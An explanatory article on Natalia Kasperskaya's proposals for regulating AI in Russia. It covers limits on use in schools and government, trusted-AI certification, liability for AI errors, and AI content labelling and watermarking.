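# Natalia Kasperskaya's proposals for regulating AI in Russia: liability, labelling and limits on use

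## Who is Natalia Kasperskaya, and what AI rules did Russia have before 2026?

Natalia Kasperskaya (born 1966; Natalya Kaspersky in many English-language sources) is a Russian software entrepreneur. She co-founded the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, is president of the data-security group InfoWatch, and chairs the board of ARPP "Otechestvenny Soft" ("Domestic Software"), which represents Russian software developers. Since 2025 she has sought a Russian law that would restrict where organisations may use AI and require them to check the systems they do use. Russia had no general AI law until 2026. Before then, it had a voluntary ethics code, a national strategy, temporary legal exemptions for companies testing new technology, and binding rules in a few fields such as medicine.

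### Her companies and her interests

Kasperskaya trained as an applied mathematician and came into software through sales. In 1994 she took charge of distributing an antivirus program that her then husband, Eugene Kaspersky, was developing with his team. They turned the business into Kaspersky Lab in 1997. She was chief executive for ten years and sold her last shares in 2011. She told *Euromoney* magazine that she was one of the first people to see that attackers would target large corporations.

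InfoWatch began as a Kaspersky Lab subsidiary, and Kasperskaya became its chief executive and majority owner in 2007. It sells to corporations, and its main product is data leak prevention software, which monitors what leaves an organisation's network and flags or blocks confidential material. InfoWatch says in *About Company* that it leads that market in Russia and neighbouring countries, employs more than 400 people and has completed over 3,500 projects. Its clients have included Russian government bodies, the bank Sberbank and several oil companies. These clients pay InfoWatch to prevent the kind of leak that occurs when an employee pastes a confidential contract into an outside chatbot.

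So she has money at stake in the rules she asks for. A law that made organisations check AI systems for security would bring work to security firms, and any legal preference for Russian-made systems would help ARPP's members. But stricter rules could also cost her money, because she and her second husband, Igor Ashmanov, have invested in Nanosemantics, a Russian chatbot developer that would have to meet any duties a law placed on developers. These interests don't make her wrong about the risks, and people who sell leak prevention are more likely than most to notice leaks.

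Kasperskaya was involved in writing security standards before the AI bills. She became head of ARPP's information security committee under the government's Digital Economy programme, which ended in 2024. According to InfoWatch's *Natalya Kaspersky Leads InfoSec Committee at 'Domestic Software'*, the members' first priorities included common standards for the Russian security industry and a model of IT threats to the national economy.

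### InfoWatch's part in testing AI

If Russian law required security checks on AI, someone would have to design and run them. InfoWatch already takes part in related work as a member of a working group of a consortium for research on the security of AI technologies, along with the Ministry of Digital Development, security vendors, banks and universities. Vartan Padaryan of the Institute for System Programming at the Russian Academy of Sciences chairs the group. His slides from May 2025, *Безопасная разработка технологий ИИ* ("Secure development of AI technologies") (Padaryan, 2025), list 23 member organisations and a plan of work that ran to December. By then the group meant to have a working pipeline of tools for testing the security of AI systems, for use in compiling a register of trusted AI.

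Padaryan's group writes requirements for secure development and supplies the tools. Another group in the consortium decides how testing should be done and has the test stands, and Padaryan marked the testing of trained models as outside his group's responsibility. InfoWatch therefore contributed to the requirements and the tools, but nothing in this plan gave it the power to pass or fail a system. One of the tests on Padaryan's list checks whether an attacker can extract confidential information from a model, which is close to InfoWatch's own business. The slides describe the group's plans, so they don't show how much of the work was running by the end of the year.

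Other members of the consortium saw the same gap that Kasperskaya wants the law to close. Alexey Sidoryuk, in *Рабочая группа №1 по подготовке предложений в нормативные правовые акты*, a presentation for the group that prepares legal proposals, complained that Russia had no standards or mechanisms for checking AI meant for critical infrastructure and state information systems. He works for Positive Technologies, another security vendor, so his commercial position is much like hers. Alexander Shoitov (2025), in *Безопасность искусственного интеллекта* ("The security of artificial intelligence"), described the ministry's work with the consortium on a matrix of threats to the same systems, with trials planned in Tatarstan, Novosibirsk and Sakhalin. A consortium member had already catalogued 61 threats that arise when developers build software with machine-learning models, and 141 available remedies.

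### The 2021 ethics code

Kasperskaya's public comments on AI risk date back to at least 26 October 2021, when the AI ethics code opened for signature at a forum in Moscow. TASS's *AI Code of Ethics will help eliminate risks* reported her saying that the code was meant to remove "some of these risks", and that anyone interested in developing and using AI should consider possible dangers to cybersecurity. Supporting this voluntary code was far from demanding legislation. It is unclear when she first asked for binding rules, but by 2025 she was helping to write some in the working-group draft. In July 2026, BFM.ru's *Касперская* (2026) reported her objection that the government's AI bill had lost its original purpose of containing the risks of neural networks.

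The code itself is the work of the AI Alliance, an industry body, with support from the government's Analytical Center, the Ministry of Economic Development and academics. Buryaga, Djuzhoma and Artemenko (2025), in *Shaping Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Model*, summarise its six principles. Several anticipate the later arguments over legislation:

- People always bear responsibility for the consequences of AI, and must keep it under control.
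- AI should make no managerial decisions and no moral choices.
- A person dealing with AI should always be aware of it.
- Whoever introduces an AI system should first assess the risk that it will violate human rights, and should have a system for managing risks.

The remaining provisions cover matters such as public benefit, fair competition and honest information about what a system can do. They also provide for voluntary certification.

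The second item on that list is broad. Taken literally, a ban on managerial decisions would cover much ordinary business automation, yet large banks have signed the code, probably because signing commits them to little. The code is advisory, joining is voluntary, and ignoring a principle is not in itself an offence. A commission has monitored compliance since 2022. Buryaga and colleagues see two ways the code could still acquire some force: the state could make signing a condition of financial support, or companies could copy its provisions into their own rules and their contracts with partners. From the start, the code has covered only ethical questions about AI that Russian law leaves unregulated.

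By April 2025, 335 businesses, 21 federal and regional agencies and 50 international parties had adopted the AI ethics code. The list of signatories, *Подписанты Кодекса этики в сфере ИИ* (2025), includes InfoWatch, Nanosemantics, Sber, Yandex and VK. It also includes the software association RUSSOFT, but not ARPP, another software association. Kasperskaya does not appear to have said publicly how well she thinks the code has worked since 2021.

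### How a Russian bill becomes law

The state needs a federal law, or a by-law issued under one, to impose AI rules on a company that has not agreed to them voluntarily. Under the Russian constitution, the president, the government, the Federation Council, individual senators, Duma deputies and regional legislatures may all introduce bills, as may the highest courts on matters within their competence. Ministries may not, so the Ministry of Digital Development can write a bill and put it out for comment, but the government as a whole has to submit it. A senator can submit a bill alone, so a draft that a senator sponsors can reach parliament without going through the ministry. A bill that would cost the federal budget money needs a written opinion from the government first.

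Every bill starts in the State Duma and normally goes through three readings. Deputies vote on the general idea in the first, work through amendments in the second, and approve or reject the finished text in the third. An ordinary federal law needs 226 of the Duma's 450 votes. The text then goes to the Federation Council, which has 14 days to accept or reject it and cannot rewrite it. If the senators reject it, the two houses can look for a compromise, or the Duma can override them with a two-thirds majority. The president then has 14 days to sign the law or send it back.

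Russian laws often leave thresholds, procedures and lists to later government decrees, which ministries draft and which need no vote in parliament. For example, the main provisions of the 2026 AI law, Law 243-FZ, took effect on 1 September, and in October the ministry announced that it was preparing six decrees to specify them, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Закон для нейросети* (2026) ("A law for the neural network"). Someone who wants strict checks on AI therefore has to secure them in both the statute and the decrees.

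### The national strategy and the binding rules

President Vladimir Putin approved Russia's national AI strategy, which runs to 2030, by decree in October 2019 and revised it in February 2024. It is a planning document that sets tasks for the state, and it leaned away from the sort of law Kasperskaya wants. According to Buryaga and colleagues, it favoured flexible, informal regulation with few administrative barriers, on the view that no single framework law could cover so many technologies and that forcing one through would hold them back.

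Neznamov, Chache and Churilova (2025), in *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?*, count 28 areas for regulation in the 2024 revision, compared with 9 in the old version. Under the revision, officials were to decide how far developers are responsible for large generative models. It also added definitions of trustworthy AI and large foundation models, ideas that reappear in later bills. All three authors work at Sberbank, which signed the ethics code, and they defend the mix of law, ethics and technical standards that Russia had at the time. They also cite surveys in which the share of AI developers who saw regulation as a major obstacle fell from 35% in 2021 to 22% in 2023. But those developers were working under very few binding AI rules, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would fare under a strict law.

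A federal law of July 2020 provides for experimental legal regimes, Russia's version of regulatory sandboxes. The government approves a programme for a particular technology, and participants may disregard specified legal provisions while they test it. Buryaga and colleagues counted 16 regimes, 13 of which concerned unmanned vehicles. Under one, companies including the truck maker KAMAZ test driverless lorries on the motorway between Moscow and St Petersburg. Under another, Yandex tests cars in parts of Moscow with a test driver on board.

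These regimes also produced Russia's most concrete rules on who pays when AI causes harm. A July 2024 amendment requires participants to insure their civil liability for harm to people's life, health or property and for damage to companies' property. When harm occurs, a special commission investigates and issues an opinion meant to help identify who was responsible. These rules cover only companies that have sought an exemption from existing law, so they don't apply to a bank or hospital that uses AI under the ordinary rules.

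Rules were stricter in medicine, where software that counts as a medical product, including AI, needs state registration. Since 2020 the registration rules have had specific provisions for AI systems. Neznamov and colleagues also describe a 2023 law that requires websites to tell visitors when they use recommendation algorithms and to publish the rules by which those algorithms work. Outside medicine, there was no compulsory certification of AI, only a voluntary scheme called Intellimetrics and a growing number of national technical standards. The open question was whether to extend state checks before use from medicine, where mistakes can kill, to other fields.

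### The draft of April 2025

In 2016, Dmitry Grishin, co-founder of the internet company Mail.ru, proposed a robotics bill, mainly to start a public debate. A research centre followed with a model convention on robots and AI in 2017. The draft "On the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Russia" was a more serious attempt at a general law. Legal scholars, technical experts and people from the IT industry wrote it. Public discussion began in February 2025, and by April the draft was being discussed in the Duma.

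It centred on ranking AI systems by risk, much as the European Union's AI Act does. The highest category, "unacceptable" risk, covered systems that threaten the security of individuals, society or the state and violate fundamental rights. Nobody would be allowed to develop or operate them. This definition leaves much to the judgment of whoever classifies the systems, whereas the EU act names particular practices, such as social scoring and the manipulation of behaviour.

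The draft also provided for labelling. According to www1.ru's *Technology Development or Security?*, it included compulsory state certification and made developers liable when neural networks cause harm. Buryaga and colleagues describe a wider liability, covering those involved in developing or operating a system, with compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk systems. It is not clear from either account how developers and operators would share liability for a particular accident. The exclusive right to a work made with AI would go to the person whose creative contribution was essential or, if there was no such person, to the system's operator.

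Andrey Svintsov, deputy chairman of the Duma's information policy committee, wanted to begin with compulsory labelling of content. Experts quoted by www1.ru feared that hasty and strict rules would restrict companies and users and set the technology back. Buryaga and colleagues also argued for going slowly, quoting the jurists Baturin and Polubinskaya, who wrote that one cannot design a system of legal regulation for "things whose operating principles are not fully understood". This is a fair warning against writing detailed technical requirements too soon, but a much weaker objection to limits on use, because not understanding how a system works is also a reason to keep it out of places where its errors would be dangerous.

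The draft did not move quickly. In August 2025 the consultancy Kesarev reported in *AI Regulation in Russia* that the country still had no comprehensive AI regulation. It expected the first substantive results from a multi-party Duma working group in the autumn at the earliest. Meanwhile, Kasperskaya worked on a narrower draft, on risky uses of generative AI, in a working group under Senator Vladimir Kozhin.

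## Where would Kasperskaya restrict AI, and who would check it?

Senator Kozhin set up the working group in 2025, and its draft concerned generative AI, which produces text, images or code. ComNews's *Глава АРПП раскритиковала законопроект Минцифры об ИИ* (2026) reported Kasperskaya's description of the draft, which she posted on her Telegram channel in July 2026. The draft would not restrict what developers build. It would limit the use of AI in education, public administration, lawmaking and other areas that directly affect people's lives, and it would create a status of "trusted AI" for systems that pass a check. She was criticising the government's bill at the time, so she described only the points on which the two texts differed.

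The group worked under the Federation Council's committee on constitutional legislation and state building, which Andrei Klishas chairs. Nakanune.ru's *Касперская* (2026) placed the group in the State Duma, almost certainly by mistake, since the committee belongs to the Federation Council and Kozhin sits there. The Duma had its own AI working group, which may explain the confusion.

### What did Putin support?

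Kasperskaya says that the draft was presented to President Putin on 9 December 2025 and that he supported it. On that day Putin met the presidential Human Rights Council, a consultative body created by decree in 2004. Critics say that the council fails to challenge him and that Kremlin-friendly figures have replaced ousted members, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Adds War Supporters to Russia’s Human Rights Council* (2025). Igor Ashmanov, Kasperskaya's husband and the head of the company Kribrum, told the meeting that Russia still lacked regulation of AI. His speech was probably the presentation she refers to.

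Putin replied cautiously that something should be done, "but no one knows exactly what to do", according to TASS's *AI is double-edged sword — Putin*. He said Russians would lose everything they care about if they refused to use such tools or used them thoughtlessly. The Ukrainian outlet UNN, in *People are waiting for Russian soldiers*, also reported his worry that young people would press a button instead of thinking, which is close to Kasperskaya's argument about schools. The remarks TASS quotes express sympathy with the concern but don't commit him to any particular text. The item is only a few paragraphs long and mentions neither a bill nor an endorsement, though Putin may have said more. He still held both positions almost a year later, in November 2026, when he called for effective protection against AI threats and warned against excessive bans, as Парламентская газета's *Путин поручил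 защитить россиян от угроз ИИ* (2026) reported.

It is also unclear how finished the draft was in December. On 25 March 2026, ForkLog's *Russia Considers Limiting AI Use in Education*, citing the newspaper Vedomosti, reported that Kasperskaya said the group was developing "sanitary rules" for neural networks in schools and universities. She did not specify the measures. The government had published its own bill for public comment a week earlier.

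Kasperskaya complains that the Ministry of Digital Development spent six months heavily reworking the group's bill, but these dates fit better with different people writing two texts in parallel. If so, the ministry cannot have reworked a draft that it never adopted. Both texts included "trusted" models, but Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported in June 2026 that the government had removed them from the final version of its bill.

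### Limits on use, none on development

Kasperskaya would leave AI development alone because she accepts the warning from AI's "apologists" that Russia might otherwise fall behind. She applies this common argument against regulation only to building AI systems. She worries about organisations using them where their mistakes affect people who did not choose them. She complained that the ministry's bill would let people use AI in place of textbooks or to write laws.

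There is a good practical reason to regulate how AI is used rather than the model itself. One general-purpose model can write both a birthday greeting and a school syllabus, and the state has little interest in the greeting. Unlike a rule about the model, a rule about schools would cover the syllabus but not the greeting.

Early in 2026, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko took a similar line, saying that officials had identified "five to seven areas" in which the use of AI needed legislation, according to the Institute of the Information Society. Kasperskaya named three areas in her Telegram post and added "and so on", but a statute needs a closed list or a usable test. The phrase "directly affects people's lives" is too broad to be much of a test because, taken literally, it covers hospitals, courts, employers and any bank that decides on loans.

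In another respect, the draft may be too narrow. It concerns generative AI, but the risk to citizens does not seem to depend on whether software generates text. Programs that score benefit applications or pick taxpayers for audit are usually not generative. An agency could therefore refuse someone benefits because of an unchecked scoring model, yet need clearance for a chatbot that explains how to apply.

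The European Union's AI Act also regulates largely by use and counts education among its high-risk areas, but the education uses it lists mostly concern admission, assessment and exam monitoring. Kasperskaya's objection to replacing textbooks goes further because it concerns how schools teach.

As evidence on education, she cited data from Antiplagiat, a plagiarism-detection system, that about 25% of students use AI when writing papers, and surveys in which 87% admitted using neural networks in some way. She concluded, "We risk producing a completely uneducated generation." The 87% figure is weak evidence of harm, because it includes any student who asks a chatbot to explain a formula. Surveys by RANEPA, a state academy that trains public officials, provide stronger evidence. They found that by 2024 more than 80% of students had sought help from AI, and about half had used it to cheat.

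Pyotr Ototsky of RANEPA pointed out that many foreign universities banned students from using AI in 2023 and lifted the bans within a year or two. Timofey Voronin of Moscow State University thinks that formal bans don't work and that tracking students' use is nearly impossible, so universities should teach students to use the tools properly. Mikhail Semenov, a lawyer at the cloud company Cloud.ru, added that employers often see skill with neural networks as an advantage or even a necessity.

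These objections are strong against policing students but much weaker against a rule for schools. An inspector cannot see what a teenager types at home, but can easily find out which product a school has bought and uses in lessons. Similarly, nobody can stop a deputy's assistant from asking a chatbot for a first version of a bill, but parliament can decide which systems its staff may use officially. So the draft looks enforceable where it restricts institutions, but it would leave most of the cheating that Kasperskaya cites untouched.

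### How the check would work

Kasperskaya wrote that the draft counts on three testers:

- FSTEC, the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control, which sets rules for protecting information in state systems and certifies security products.
- The FSB, the security service, whose existing duties include certifying encryption.
- The consortium for research on the security of AI technologies, which includes the Institute for System Programming, a national centre for digital cryptography, the Academy of Cryptography and more than ten companies that develop AI.

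She did not say how they would divide the work. They could follow FSTEC's existing process for certifying security products, in which a maker applies to FSTEC, an accredited laboratory tests the product, a certification body reviews the laboratory's findings, and FSTEC issues a certificate that lasts for up to five years. For AI, the consortium could supply the tests and the test stands, and the FSB could examine whatever falls under its powers. A system that passed would go on the register of trusted AI that the consortium was already planning in 2025, and a school or ministry would consult the register before buying.

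The content of the tests matters more than who runs them. The consortium plans to test systems for data leaks, which are a security problem. A system could pass every security test and still give wrong answers or treat some groups of people worse than others. The consortium would need different tests and different experts to find those faults.

Some of what is missing already exists elsewhere. The Institute of the Information Society has prepared a Russian national standard on assessing the impact of AI systems, GOST R 72514-2026, from the international standard ISO/IEC 42005. An impact assessment covers a system's possible effects on people, which a security test does not. No known provision of the working-group draft refers to the standard. According to the law firm KKMP's *Требования к программному обеспечению и моделям искусственного интеллекта* (2026), a separate law changed the admission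 rules for software in critical infrastructure and state information systems from 1 March 2026. An agency running such a system might therefore have to meet two sets of requirements, and it is unclear whether meeting one would count towards the other.

Several other things remain undefined in Kasperskaya's description:

- whether the testers examine the model alone or the whole product, with its filters, instructions and reference documents;
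- whether all three testers must agree, and who decides if they don't;
- how long the status lasts, who can withdraw it, and whether a developer can appeal;
- whether a trusted system may then work in any restricted area, or whether some uses stay closed to every system.

### A chatbot in place of a textbook

Suppose a school wants to replace its history textbook with a chatbot. The draft applies because the chatbot is generative AI and would be used in education. It restricts the school, but the company that built the chatbot can go on improving it and selling it to adults.

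The outcome depends on the last of those open points. If trusted status unlocks restricted uses, the school can go ahead once the testers approve the company's chatbot. If some uses stay banned even for trusted systems, the school would have to keep the textbook even if the testers approved the chatbot, though it might be able to offer the chatbot for practice questions. Kasperskaya's complaint about the ministry's bill suggests that she wants the second result, since she gave AI replacing textbooks as an example of what a law should prevent.

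Russian schools choose textbooks from a federal list that the education ministry approves after expert review. On the first reading, a chatbot could replace a textbook without this review, after passing only a security check. Yet a chatbot is harder to vet than a book because each pupil gets different answers, and no expert can read them all in advance. This supports her instinct that schools shouldn't make the swap freely. It also means that FSTEC and the FSB are the wrong bodies to approve it, unless education experts join them.

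People working on the AI ethics code have noticed the same problem. Their draft annex for education, *Проект кодекса этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта в образовании* (2025), calls for a procedure for qualified people to assess whether a system is appropriate, effective and ethically acceptable. A companion set of recommendations, *Этический светофор* (2025) ("Ethical traffic light"), sorts uses in education into prohibited, restricted and permitted, and stresses that the category depends on context. Both documents are voluntary, but a binding law could borrow their criteria, which are better suited to judging the history chatbot than a security laboratory's would be.

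Content review also carries the risk that officials will take "trusted" to mean politically acceptable. In 2024 Valery Fadeyev, head of Russia's Human Rights Council, said he was outraged that the voice assistants Alisa and Marusya would not answer "Who does Donbas belong to?", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Head of Russia’s Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants for avoiding politics* (2024). Users would ask a history chatbot such questions every day. Kasperskaya's description doesn't give the testers power over political answers, but they could easily acquire it if trust is vaguely defined.

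Some harms to children depend more on how a chatbot behaves than on where it is used. On 30 November 2026, Vedomosti's *В СПЧ предложили запретить нейросетям имитировать дружбу с детьми* reported that the Human Rights Council had called for a law against AI systems imitating friendship with users, to protect children. Such a law would cover a companion app on a child's phone, which a limit on use in schools would not. But it would have to regulate how developers design their products, which Kasperskaya's draft avoids.

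### What developers would pay

The law can restrict how AI is used and leave its development free, but the two are harder to separate economically, because developers pay for research partly out of sales, and schools and government bodies are large customers. If those customers can buy only trusted systems, a company that wants their business has to prepare for the check from the start by documenting its training data, keeping records of changes and perhaps maintaining a separate version for the state. Yandex or Sber can absorb these costs much more easily than a firm with twenty employees.

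The size of the effect would depend on the length of the list. If it restricted only a few uses, developers would keep most of their market. Russia has required state registration of medical AI for years, and companies still develop it. A trusted label might even increase sales to officials who now hesitate to buy. But if the list grew to cover everything that directly affects people's lives, Kasperskaya's promise of free development would mean little.

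### Systems that change every week

A certificate describes the version the testers examined. Developers of AI products often change the model, its instructions or its filters within weeks, and retraining can alter answers on subjects the developer never meant to affect. Repeating a full examination after each change would be too slow, but freezing the approved version delays repairs when someone discovers a new way to attack the system.

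FSTEC has faced a milder form of this problem with ordinary security software. It can certify a maker's development process, which lets the maker test changes to a certified product itself instead of returning to an outside laboratory. An AI scheme could work similarly, with automatic tests after every update and a new examination when the developer replaces the underlying model. The tools the consortium planned to build would suit this. The scheme would still rely on developers to run the tests honestly, so the testers would need the right to make unannounced checks on the version that schools actually use. Kasperskaya does not appear to have explained how the draft would handle updates.

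### The testers' own interests

Kasperskaya cites the consortium's breadth as a reason to trust the check, and it does bring in expertise that regulators lack. But more than ten of its members develop AI. They could judge their own products or their competitors', and even if they never vote on a particular system, they could help write requirements that their own systems already meet. Kasperskaya objects that the government's bill serves two large companies, and her own proposal is open to a similar objection.

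FSTEC and the FSB don't sell AI, so they have no such commercial motive. But the FSB has a different motive because it gathers intelligence, and a detailed list of weaknesses in systems used across Russia would be useful to it for purposes other than fixing them.

The commercial conflict of interest has familiar remedies. The consortium already separates writing requirements from testing. A law could go further by letting only FSTEC grant or refuse the status, excluding any company with a stake in the outcome, and requiring publication of the criteria and the reasons for each refusal. Without such rules, a small developer whose system failed could not tell whether it was rejected for being unsafe or for being unwelcome competition.

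## Who should answer for AI errors, and should AI content be labelled?

Kasperskaya has said much less about who should pay for damage caused by AI errors than about where organisations may use AI. In her reported criticism of the government's bill in July 2026, she did not say who should be liable, which AI content should be labelled, who should label it or what the penalty should be for leaving the label off. She may have taken a position elsewhere, for example in Telegram posts or talks that the press did not report.

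InfoWatch signed the AI ethics code, but signing a voluntary code is not the same as proposing a law. The code's principle of human responsibility also doesn't specify whether the programmers or the hospital that bought their program should answer for an error.

### Why the responsible party is hard to find

In some AI cases it is easy to assign responsibility, because one person had a clear duty and broke it. The Moskva news agency's *В Госдуме считают лишним регулирование применения ИИ в корпоративных делах* (2026) reports that a Moscow engineering company dismissed a senior manager for disclosing trade secrets, partly by uploading internal documents to the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and that a court refused to reinstate her. The Duma deputy Anton Tkachev concluded that companies' use of AI needs no separate law.

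Liability is harder to assign when one firm builds a model, another adapts it and a third party acts on the output. A claimant in Russia generally has to show harm, unlawful conduct and a causal link between the two. If the answer was wrong, the fault may lie in the original training data, the second firm's adjustments, the customer's setup or the decision to rely on the answer. The claimant usually has no access to the evidence needed to identify the cause, and each firm can blame another. Melnikova (2024), in *Проблема «разрыва ответственности»*, recommends that Russian lawyers adopt the English term "responsibility gap" for cases where it is hard to establish who caused the harm and hold them to account.

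The March 2026 draft tried to narrow this gap by naming the roles. According to the law firm KKMP, it gave separate lists of duties to the model developer, the system operator, the service owner and the user. A company that calls someone else's model over the internet, or adds its own instructions, filters or document search to one, would be an operator. If it also opened the system to outside users, it would be a service owner as well. KKMP grouped companies that fine-tune an existing model with those that create their own, apparently as developers, so a small firm could take on a developer's duties by training an existing model for a few extra days. These lists would still help a court, which could ask who had broken a duty without reconstructing how a neural network reached its answer.

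Most of this was dropped before the bill became law. Elena Butaeva, a law lecturer at the Baltic Federal University, wrote in Rossiyskaya Gazeta in July 2026 that the bill had lost eight substantial articles. The final law defines the legal status of developers, places a few duties on website owners and leaves users out. She thinks it should have set out rights and duties for all three groups.

### A missed tumour under current law

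Suppose one company trains a model on medical images, and a second company turns it into a tool for reading chest scans and sells it to a hospital. The tool marks a patient's scan as clear, the doctor agrees, and eight months later another hospital finds a tumour that was visible on the first scan.

The patient's simplest claim is against the first hospital. Under Article 1068 of the Civil Code, an employer pays for harm that its employees cause at work. Article 1064 presumes fault, so the hospital must prove it was not to blame. The patient still has to show that the missed finding caused the harm, usually through a forensic medical examination. If the tumour was already untreatable by the first scan, the error may have changed little. A hospital that loses can seek money from the doctor, but labour law normally caps the amount at one month's average pay.

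Suing the software companies is harder. The Civil Code makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective goods without proof of fault, but only if the goods were acquired for consumer purposes, which probably excludes a hospital's diagnostic software. A lawyer could argue instead that the tool is a "source of increased danger", like a car or explosives, whose owner pays for harm regardless of fault. This argument seems weak for a program that marks up scans, and it would make the hospital liable rather than the software company, since the hospital possesses the tool.

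So the patient can sue the hospital. The hospital might defeat a claim based on fault if it can show that it bought a registered product, trained its staff and followed the instructions. The patient could still argue that the diagnosis was a defective service, for which the code does not require fault. If the hospital pays, whether it can recover the money from its supplier depends largely on their contract, which the supplier probably wrote.

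### Dividing the blame

Oleg Kipkaev heads the department of the Prosecutor General's Office that oversees compliance with IT law. At a round table in the Federation Council on 29 September 2026, he called for a clear division of responsibility between the developer, the organisation that deployed the system and the person who used its result, according to Парламентская газета. He objected to arrangements where a person formally answers for a decision but has no real power to change it.

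This objection matters a great deal for the doctor. If the hospital allows two minutes per scan and the tool gives a result without marking the area it is based on, the doctor's signature is close to a formality, and the hospital should answer for organising the work that way. If the doctor had time and the tumour was plain to see, the doctor is at fault, and the hospital answers for the doctor as employer. If the supplier knew that the tool performed badly on the hospital's type of scanner and didn't disclose it, the supplier should pay. Kipkaev offered his principle to legislators and set no percentages or order of payment, but it gives a court sensible things to look for.

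A week later, Senator Artem Sheikin, first deputy chairman of the Federation Council committee under which Kasperskaya's working group wrote its draft, gave a more confident account. In regions.ru's *Нейросети в медицине и банках* (2026), he expected liability for AI errors in fields such as medicine and banking to fall on creators, manufacturers and users. Legislators were still discussing how to divide it, but he said they would settle all the disputed points soon. He did not make clear whether "user" meant the doctor or the hospital.

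Sheikin's model is the law on highly automated vehicles, which he thinks describes liability very well. But liability is easier to assign after a car crash, which everyone can see and which involves a vehicle with an identifiable owner, than after an AI tool misses a tumour. The tumour may stay hidden for months, and the supplier may have updated the tool several times by then. Sheikin also said that people would be able to demand that a human specialist review an AI decision. This would help someone refused a bank loan, but it would do little for the patient with the missed tumour, who had no reason to question a clear scan and whose doctor had already reviewed it.

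Dividing liability can leave victims worse off. Suppose a court values the harm at 3 million roubles and assigns 60% to the supplier, 30% to the hospital and 10% to the doctor, whose share the hospital pays. If each owes only its share and the supplier is bankrupt, the patient collects 1.2 million. The Civil Code already has a better rule for people who cause harm jointly. The victim can claim the whole sum from any of them, and they then settle the shares among themselves. A new law should keep this rule and use percentages only to settle those shares.

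Kazantsev (2025), in *Legal Mechanisms for Distributing the Responsibility for the Harm*, proposes another way to protect the victim, subsidiary liability. In Russian law, the claimant then turns first to the main debtor and, if that debtor does not pay, to a second one. The lawyer Ilya Vasilchuk told Izvestia, in *Юрист рассказал об ответственности за причиненный ИИ вред* (2026), that a Vietnamese law in force since March 2026 sets out when the developer, the operator or a third party who interfered with the algorithm is liable to the user. In November 2026, experts discussing bad advice from AI agents also rejected the search for a single culprit, which Vedomosti summed up as a dead end.

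### Would compulsory insurance help?

At a conference in Kazan on 31 October 2026, experts proposed compulsory insurance for owners of AI systems, according to Garant.ru's *Эксперты предлагают ввести обязательное страхование для владельцев систем ИИ* (2026). The April 2025 draft and the rules for Russia's experimental regimes contain similar requirements.

How much the insurance helps the patient would depend largely on the details of the policy. Under ordinary liability insurance, the insurer pays only once someone has established that the hospital is liable, so the patient still needs the lawsuit or a settlement. Under a no-fault policy, the insurer would pay on proof that the tool missed a visible tumour and that the delay did harm. The insurer could then pursue the supplier itself, with more money and expertise than a patient has. But no-fault cover costs more, and insurers have few past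 claims on which to base a price. If the premium is high, a small hospital might do without a tool that catches more tumours than it misses.

Insurance could also reinforce the checks Kasperskaya wants, if insurers charged less for systems that had passed them. Her proposals apply earlier than any of these schemes, because they concern whether the hospital may use the tool at all. Kipkaev comes closest to her because he too starts from how a system is used. He would treat a system that finds documents or drafts text more lightly than one that assesses people or affects their benefits and permits. If the two approaches were combined, a supplier whose tool had "trusted" status would cite it in court as proof of proper care, and neither Kasperskaya nor Kipkaev has dealt with this problem. A law that introduces the status should say that it does not excuse the developer, or the check could weaken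 the position of the people it is meant to protect.

### From compulsory labels to a button

Labelling has moved faster than liability, though not always in the same direction. Andrey Svintsov, a Duma deputy who wanted AI regulation to start with labelling, said in April 2025 that control over AI content was inevitable, according to www1.ru. The general draft law on AI from that month was never enacted.

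Two narrower bills followed. KKMP describes bill 1069302-8, which would amend the law on information to require labels on video created or altered with AI. Its companion, 1069331-8, would amend the Code of Administrative Offences to penalise missing labels. On 14 November 2025, the responsible Duma committee decided to send the first bill to the Duma Council, which plans the chamber's work. This step comes before the first reading. Neither bill seems to have passed by the summer of 2026, when the government still described labelling as voluntary.

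The March 2026 draft's general rules for AI, which included labelling, would have taken effect on 1 September 2027 and could have affected any foreign system used in Russia, according to mv.legal's *Russia Unveils New AI Bill*. Public consultation ran until 15 April. By early July, the government had replaced the duty to label with an instruction that platforms give users the option to label AI content, BFM.ru reported. Deputy Prime Minister Grigorenko's office expected demand for labels in mass communications, education and advertising, according to Govorit Moskva's *Кабмин* (2026).

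This version became law when Putin signed Law 243-FZ on 26 July. From 1 March 2027, platforms with more than 500,000 Russian users a day must let people indicate that they used AI to make audio or visual material, but the law in effect leaves users to decide whether to do so. The platforms do not have to look for such material themselves, as the media specialist Ekaterina Dashevskaya explained in Izvestia's *Кнопка для нейросети* (2026).

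Within a month, a working group had drafted amendments that would require users to label AI images, audio and video, CNews reported in *Российских пользователей обяжут маркировать материалы, созданные нейросетями* (2026). It is unclear whether the amendments have since reached the Duma. If they pass, they will bring back the labelling duty that was first proposed and then changed to an option.

These measures would do little to address Kasperskaya's complaints. A school that replaces a textbook with a chatbot already knows it is using AI, and a label would not tell the teacher whether an answer is correct. She also worries about students' papers, but these are text, and both the button and the August amendments concern images, audio and video.

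### Visible labels and hidden watermarks

A visible label is a caption, a logo in the corner of a video or a spoken warning. It costs almost nothing and needs no special equipment to read, but cropping the picture removes it. *In Transparency We Trust?* (Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh, 2024) rated such labels poorly because they depend on the viewer noticing and caring, and because bad actors can easily avoid them. A label may also fail to prevent the harm, since a caption saying that a sexual video is fake does little to help the person who appears in it.

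A digital watermark is a hidden pattern that software can detect. Yuri Markin of the Institute for System Programming lists several uses for watermarks in his slides *Технологические возможности маркировки контента* (2026). A watermark can identify a file's owner or source. If each copy has a different watermark, the owner can also tell whose copy was leaked. Tracing leaks is closer to InfoWatch's business than to the problem of deepfakes.

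Developers watermark an image by slightly changing many pixels in a pattern too faint to see. To watermark text, they have to influence the model's choice of words. In one common method, a secret rule divides the vocabulary in two before each word, differently each time, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from the "green" half. Readers don't notice the difference, but a detector that knows the rule can detect the watermark by counting the green words.

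In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 should be green, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 140 is more than five standard deviations above that and would occur by chance in about one in a hundred million such texts. The same proportion is much weaker evidence in a short text, because chance alone would produce at least 14 green words out of 20 about 6% of the time. A detector can therefore provide useful evidence about an essay but almost none about a short comment.

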